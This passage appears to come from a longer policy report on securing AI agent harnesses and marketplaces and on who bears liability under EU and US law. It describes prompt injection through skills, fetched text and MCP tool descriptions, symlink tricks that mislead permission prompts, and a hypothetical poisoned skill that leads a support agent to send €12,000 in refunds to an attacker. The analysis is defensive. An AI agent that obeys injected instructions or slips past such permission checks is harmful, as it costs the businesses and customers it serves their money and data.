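The macro case has the best evidence, because Proofpoint measured what attackers did and Microsoft didn't control the count. Google's 98 percent fall is larger, but it mostly measures what ordinary developers gave up. The laboratory test of Manifest V3 helps find gaps, but it can't show what happened to Chrome's users.

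None of these cases had a proper comparison group. For Manifest V3, Firefox could provide one because it kept more of the old powers. Someone could measure how many Chrome and Firefox users had a malicious extension over several years, though the two groups would differ in other ways. A harness maker could get a better comparison by applying a restriction to a random half of its customers for a few months. It would have to count all losses, however they occurred, not just blocked actions.

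A restriction can also reduce harm even when attackers switch to another method. Thieves who turned to reading notifications got only part of a message, and gangs that had relied on macros had to keep testing new files. A restriction fails if the substitute takes as little effort and works as well, which may be the case with ClickFix. The five cases suggest that a platform should look for the likely substitute before it announces a restriction, since Microsoft's announcement gave attackers months to prepare.

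### Unrestricted shell access

A shell tool lets an agent run any command on a computer, much as a macro could run almost any program. The bicycle shop's support agent doesn't need this. A harness for office work could leave the tool out, and few of its users would notice.

Coding agents need to run commands, so the better model for them is Microsoft's rule about where a file came from. The harness could confine an agent's commands to a sandbox once the agent had read a web page or a message from a stranger. Many harnesses already have a sandbox but leave it optional. The harness would also need to track the outside text wherever it went. If the agent summarized a web page in a note and later treated the note as its own, the restriction would have the same gap that Microsoft's rule had for documents inside container files.

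This would inconvenience developers. A coding agent reads documentation and other people's packages all day, so most sessions would soon be in the sandbox, where installing software or reaching a test server might fail. Without an easy way to allow one project folder or one server, developers would turn the whole restriction off.

Attackers who lost shell access would have at least two substitutes. One is an interpreter such as Python, so restricting only the shell would achieve little. Attackers could also inject an instruction that makes the agent tell the user to run a command, as in ClickFix. The ClawHavoc skills on ClawHub already told users to install malware as a "prerequisite". The harness could warn users when a suggested command comes from outside text, but some would run it anyway.

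### Credentials the agent can read

An agent seldom needs to see a password or an API key, so a separate program could hold the key and add it to approved requests, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Google Play's limits followed similar reasoning. An app confirming a phone number needs only one code from the person's messages, and Google's policy page directs developers to narrower alternatives.

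With this arrangement, an injected instruction could not copy the key into an email, and malware on the same machine could not read it from a settings file. But an attacker who controlled the agent could still send requests through the program that held the key, so the program would also have to limit those requests. For the shop, it could allow the agent to look up one customer's orders but refuse to export the whole list.

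The fake exchange apps suggest that attackers would look next in mailboxes, where an agent that can't read a password may still be able to read password-reset links and one-time codes. A harness maker that hides credentials should have its mail tool hide those messages as well. The program holding the keys would also become a more attractive target, as Drift's store of customer tokens was.

The shop would lose very little, because its staff never need to see the mail tool's key. The extra work would fall mainly on developers. Someone has to build support for each service, and many MCP servers are still set up to use a permanent key. A developer trying to find out why a login fails may also need to see the key, so the rule would need exceptions. Google's experience with Tasker is a reason to decide who qualifies for an exception before the rule takes effect.

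### Instructions fetched after installation

Some skills fetch more instructions from a website after a marketplace has reviewed them. The marketplace could copy Chrome's ban on remote code and require every instruction to be in the package. Authors would then have to submit a new version to change the instructions.

The ban would be harder to enforce for agents. Chrome can treat a program and a price list differently, but a model reads both as text, so one sentence added to a price list can act as an instruction. money-radar, the skill that steered users to its publisher's financial products, fetched a list of products and links. A rule against remote instructions might have allowed that list as data.

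The harness would therefore need to limit what the agent can do after it reads fetched text. It could let the agent use a new price from a page in its answer, but block any new payee or email recipient that the page prompted the agent to add. This would not have stopped money-radar's slanted advice, which needed no special permission.

Banning remote text would also make MCP servers that run on their developers' machines unusable. A harness can instead stop if a tool's description changes after the user has approved it, which prevented the harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment. This check covers only descriptions, so a server could still put an instruction in the results it returns.

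Legitimate skill authors would face a problem similar to the one ad blocker developers complained about. A skill that calculates sales tax needs current rates, and one that helps with programming needs current documentation. If every change required a new package and another review, users would often have old information. The marketplace could allow such skills to fetch data from addresses listed in the package, but whoever controls one of those addresses could still send text to the agent.

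## Who is answerable when the wrapper fails?

A marketplace can ban skills that fetch new instructions after installation, as Anthropic's directory policy does, but the ban doesn't settle who pays when an author breaks it. The labs' terms put the cost on the author, open-source harness makers leave most of it with the user, and new EU rules move only part of it back to software makers. A small company that loses money or data through a bad extension will probably bear most of the loss itself.

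### What the parties accept in writing

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) make developers "solely responsible" for the apps they connect to ChatGPT. If a third party sues OpenAI over an app, the app's developer must indemnify OpenAI, covering its losses and legal fees. Developers must also keep their apps reasonably secure and tell OpenAI promptly about any breach. OpenAI promises reasonable security for its own services and may test or remove apps, but it accepts no duty to monitor them.

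OpenAI also caps its liability to developers under these terms at $100, as far as the law allows. The bicycle shop would have a separate customer contract. In *OpenAI service terms put app risk on users*, a third-party summary, OraCore interprets OpenAI's service terms as leaving the risk of outside apps with customers.

Anthropic's directory terms contain a similar indemnity. Authors must also accept vulnerability reports from anyone and investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic's policy describes initial and ongoing reviews of listed software, but the terms state that it has no obligation to monitor. The notice on its Claude Code plugin directory, which Cult of Claude's *security-guidance* reproduces, warns that Anthropic can't verify that plugins won't change. Users may benefit from the reviews, but these documents don't promise them anything if a review misses something.

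Neither lab caps the indemnity it requires from a wrapper's author, but in practice it can recover only what the author can pay. A hobbyist with no assets can't cover a large claim.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes a product for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent shares its access to tools. By default the agent runs commands without asking, which the project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other program on the machine. A malicious plugin therefore counts as a flaw in OpenClaw only if the person reporting it shows that it got past a security boundary.

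These terms are clear, but they don't suit the bicycle shop. Its support agent has to read messages from strangers, and OpenClaw doesn't support sharing an agent among people who don't trust each other. If a stranger's message misled the agent, the maintainers could reasonably say that the shop had used the product in a way they had warned against.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, plans an official marketplace for plugins to its open-source harness. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reports about 35,000 third-party plugins and mentions planned security improvements but no review process. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises people to install only plugins that are from trusted sources and "have been reviewed", but it doesn't specify who should review them. The policy covers the harness in general, so the marketplace may still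 get its own reviewers. For now, the "Community plugins" link on DeepSeek's site leads to a GitHub topic page, where any developer can list a project by tagging it.

Leaving review to users works only if they can do it. Red Hat offers them a five-minute audit for Claude Code plugins, but warns that no automated defense exists against prompt injection in a plugin's skill files. That warning is slightly too pessimistic, given Guo and colleagues' scanner tests, but the shop has nobody who could tell a scanner's real warnings from its false alarms.

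### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

In July 2026 the security consultancy NCC Group published a white paper by Alex Plaskett that tried to separate flaws from intended behavior in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, reports that Plaskett considers it a vulnerability if any code runs before the user agrees to trust a project. Plaskett treats documented modes that skip approval as an accepted risk. Claude Code used to apply a project's settings before the trust prompt, which was clearly a flaw by this test.

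A failure is harder to classify when it happens after the user has trusted the project and approved the action. In *GhostApproval*, the security company Wiz describes its tests of six coding agents. Each test project contained a file that was really a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, and the agents did not properly check where the link led before writing to it. Some wrote before the user could approve, while others asked first but showed only the harmless file name. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real target, but the permission prompt didn't show it.

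*AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026), a post by the code-review vendor Hyrax, covers this dispute and another from the same month. In the second, agents on Windows looked for helper programs in the project's folder before the system folders, so a malicious project could supply a fake program that ran without approval.

| Maker | Link to a hidden file | Fake helper program |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fixed 83 days after Wiz's report | Fixed |
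| Google | Fixed after 85 days | Acknowledged, with no date for a fix |
| Cursor | Fixed after 98 days | Affected, but Hyrax gives no response |
| Augment and Windsurf | Acknowledged, with no fix by 8 July | Not among the agents Hyrax names |
| Anthropic | Rejected the report | Not among the agents Hyrax names |
| GitHub | Not tested | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity |
| OpenAI | Not tested | Closed the report as not applicable |

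Anthropic argued that the attack fell outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Cursor treated the same kind of behavior as a vulnerability, and Hyrax reports that its severity was 9.8 out of 10.

In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. According to Wiz, versions from 2.1.173 do warn users before writing to sensitive files through a link.

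Anthropic's position has some merit, because someone who trusts a malicious project can come to harm in many other ways. But approving an edit to one file isn't consent to change a different one. The harness can check where a link leads and the user usually can't. The harness maker should therefore be responsible for showing an accurate prompt, and the user can fairly be held responsible for a bad decision made after seeing it.

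The OpenClaw project doesn't treat the model as a trusted party, so it accepted a report that an agent could change protected settings. According to OSV (2026), the project rated the flaw high severity and replaced its list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones.

When a vendor accepts that a behavior is a flaw, customers normally get a patch and a public notice they can search for, but they may get neither if the vendor calls the behavior intended.

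### Policing a harness through the model

A lab can cut off access to its model, which gives it some power over other companies' harnesses. It also receives the text that a harness sends, so it may notice signs of an attack, but it can't see whether the harness uses a sandbox or how the harness stores passwords.

Anthropic used this power in 2026, mostly for reasons other than security. In January it began blocking outside harnesses that imitated Claude Code to run on customers' flat-rate subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said these harnesses produced unusual traffic without Claude Code's diagnostic data, which made it hard to help users who hit limits or lost their accounts. In April Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover use through outside harnesses, including OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the subscriptions weren't designed for such heavy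 use. Customers could still connect these harnesses if they paid for usage separately, so the limits changed the price of running an insecure harness without making it safer.

A lab could instead require outside harnesses to pass a security test. The January case suggests this would be hard to enforce, because one harness can be disguised as another. Users can also switch models. In DeepSeek's harness, the model is a plugin that can be replaced like any other, and no lab can revoke an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell harnesses that compete with the ones they would be judging, so an independent tester would be more credible.

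### EU law in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software supplied commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties begin, makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, check the components they build in, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A commercial harness that ran commands without a sandbox or approval by default would be hard to defend under these rules.

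The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as malicious code in a product's update channel. The act defines a vulnerability by whether an attacker could exploit it, so a maker can't escape the duty by calling the behavior intended.

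Developers who publish open-source code without making money from it are mostly exempt. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities can't fine them for breaches. Under the act, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it, which probably exempts some skill registries. But a company that builds a free harness into a paid product takes on a manufacturer's full duties.

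The act may not cover some agent extensions. It covers a remote service only if the service is part of a product and necessary for one of the product's functions, so a standalone MCP server running on its author's machine may fall outside it. The act also defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only written instructions may not count, although it can do as much harm as a program.

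The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive's exemption for open-source software is similar to the one in the Cyber Resilience Act.

The directive is much less useful for typical agent failures. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for work and data used for professional purposes. A leak of private data or a purely financial loss is not enough for a claim.

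The AI Act divides duties by role. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

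Under the act, a firm that builds an AI system on someone else's model becomes the provider of that system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. A support agent for bicycle parts isn't high-risk, so its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. The act doesn't make the lab that built the model responsible if another company's harness stores a password badly.

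### US law and standards

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Responsibility depends mostly on contracts, negligence claims and state law, and many courts don't let a business recover purely financial losses through a product liability claim. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about security or fail to protect them in ways it considers unfair.

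NIST, the standards institute, asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards the following month. Its standards are usually voluntary, but a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what a recognized standard recommended. A customer can also write a standard into a contract, though a ten-person company has little chance of getting a lab to accept its terms.

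### A poisoned refund skill

Suppose the bicycle shop is in the Netherlands and runs its agent on a lab's model in a free, open-source harness. It pays a freelancer €5 a month for a refund skill sold on a marketplace. On Friday 11 December 2026, an attacker uses the freelancer's stolen password to publish a new version of the skill, which the shop's harness installs automatically. Over the weekend, the skill's instructions lead the agent to send €12,000 in refunds to the attacker's accounts, while a script in the package copies the records of 4,000 customers. Staff discover the theft on Monday morning.

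| Party | What it could have done | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | Used a second login factor | Keeps out an attacker who has only the password |
| Marketplace | Held the update and notified the freelancer | Stops the attack if the freelancer reads the notice in time |
| Harness maker | Put scripts in a sandbox and required approval for payments to new accounts | Protects the records and gives staff a chance to stop the refunds |
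| Shop | Limited the agent to €500 in refunds a day | Cuts the theft to €1,500 at most, but doesn't protect the records |
| Lab | Trained the model to question the new payment instructions | Might stop the refunds, but not a script that is already running |

All five could have helped, but the marketplace and the harness maker were in the best position because one change by either would have protected every customer. A refund limit would also have been easy for the shop to set. The freelancer could have built a human approval step into the original skill, as OpenAI advises developers to do for irreversible operations, though the attacker might have removed it.

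The shop has to report first under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it decided how to use its customers' data. It must notify the Dutch regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak, and must also tell the customers if their risk is high. The freelancer sells software, so the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires them to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the malicious update. If the skill were in OpenAI's directory, the freelancer would also have to tell OpenAI.

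The harness maker probably has no duty to report if its product worked as designed. That would change if it sold the harness and the attack exploited a real flaw, such as the unchecked pins in Plugin4Shell. The lab is unlikely to have a duty to report either, because a loss of this size would hardly count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

The shop will probably pay for most of the damage. It can't use the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. It could sue the freelancer under Dutch contract law, but if the skill has 200 subscribers, the €12,000 loss equals a year of the freelancer's revenue. Free harnesses usually come with a license that disclaims liability, such as the MIT license DeepSeek uses for its harness. Whether the shop can recover anything from the marketplace or the lab depends on its contracts with them and on whether a court would enforce the liability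 limits in those contracts.

Customers could claim compensation from the shop under the GDPR for harm the leak caused them. To avoid liability, the shop would have to prove that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult if it had given a refund skill access to all 4,000 records. If customers sued the lab instead, and the skill came through the lab's directory, the lab might invoke its indemnity against the freelancer, who would then owe money to a company thousands of times larger.

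If the same update had destroyed a private user's family photos, however, that user might have a claim against the freelancer under the new directive. A court would have to decide whether the freelancer is liable for an update that a thief published, and poor protection of the publishing account would count against the freelancer.

### Duties and small developers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agents, that party is often the harness maker or the marketplace. A harness maker that pays for the losses from an unsafe default has more reason to fix it than one that can blame its users.

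The objection is that such duties could drive out small developers. On €12,000 a year, the freelancer could not easily afford insurance, a formal risk assessment and five years of guaranteed updates. A marketplace that had to pay for every malicious extension would also have good reason to list only large, well-insured publishers. The shop might then not find a refund skill it could afford.

EU law makes some allowance for small firms. Authorities can't fine a small manufacturer for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can also agree in advance not to reclaim damages from that firm. By contrast, the labs' terms require even the smallest author to promise to cover the lab's losses.

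Basic duties for authors need not be burdensome. Anthropic lists connectors for free and without a negotiated agreement, though authors must meet its security rules and accept its standard terms. It also lets anyone on a paid plan submit a plugin. It is reasonable to ask even a hobbyist to maintain a working security contact, use a second login factor and answer vulnerability reports promptly.

Each party should have heavier duties for the controls it runs, such as default settings, update systems and permission prompts. A marketplace would then be liable for ignoring a report or releasing an update without notifying the author, but not for every malicious skill that got past a careful review. This is harder to administer than automatic liability because a court would have to decide what was reasonable, but marketplaces could still list unknown authors. In the refund case, the marketplace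 would pay part of the bill if it had not notified the freelancer, and the shop would still pay for having set no limit on refunds.
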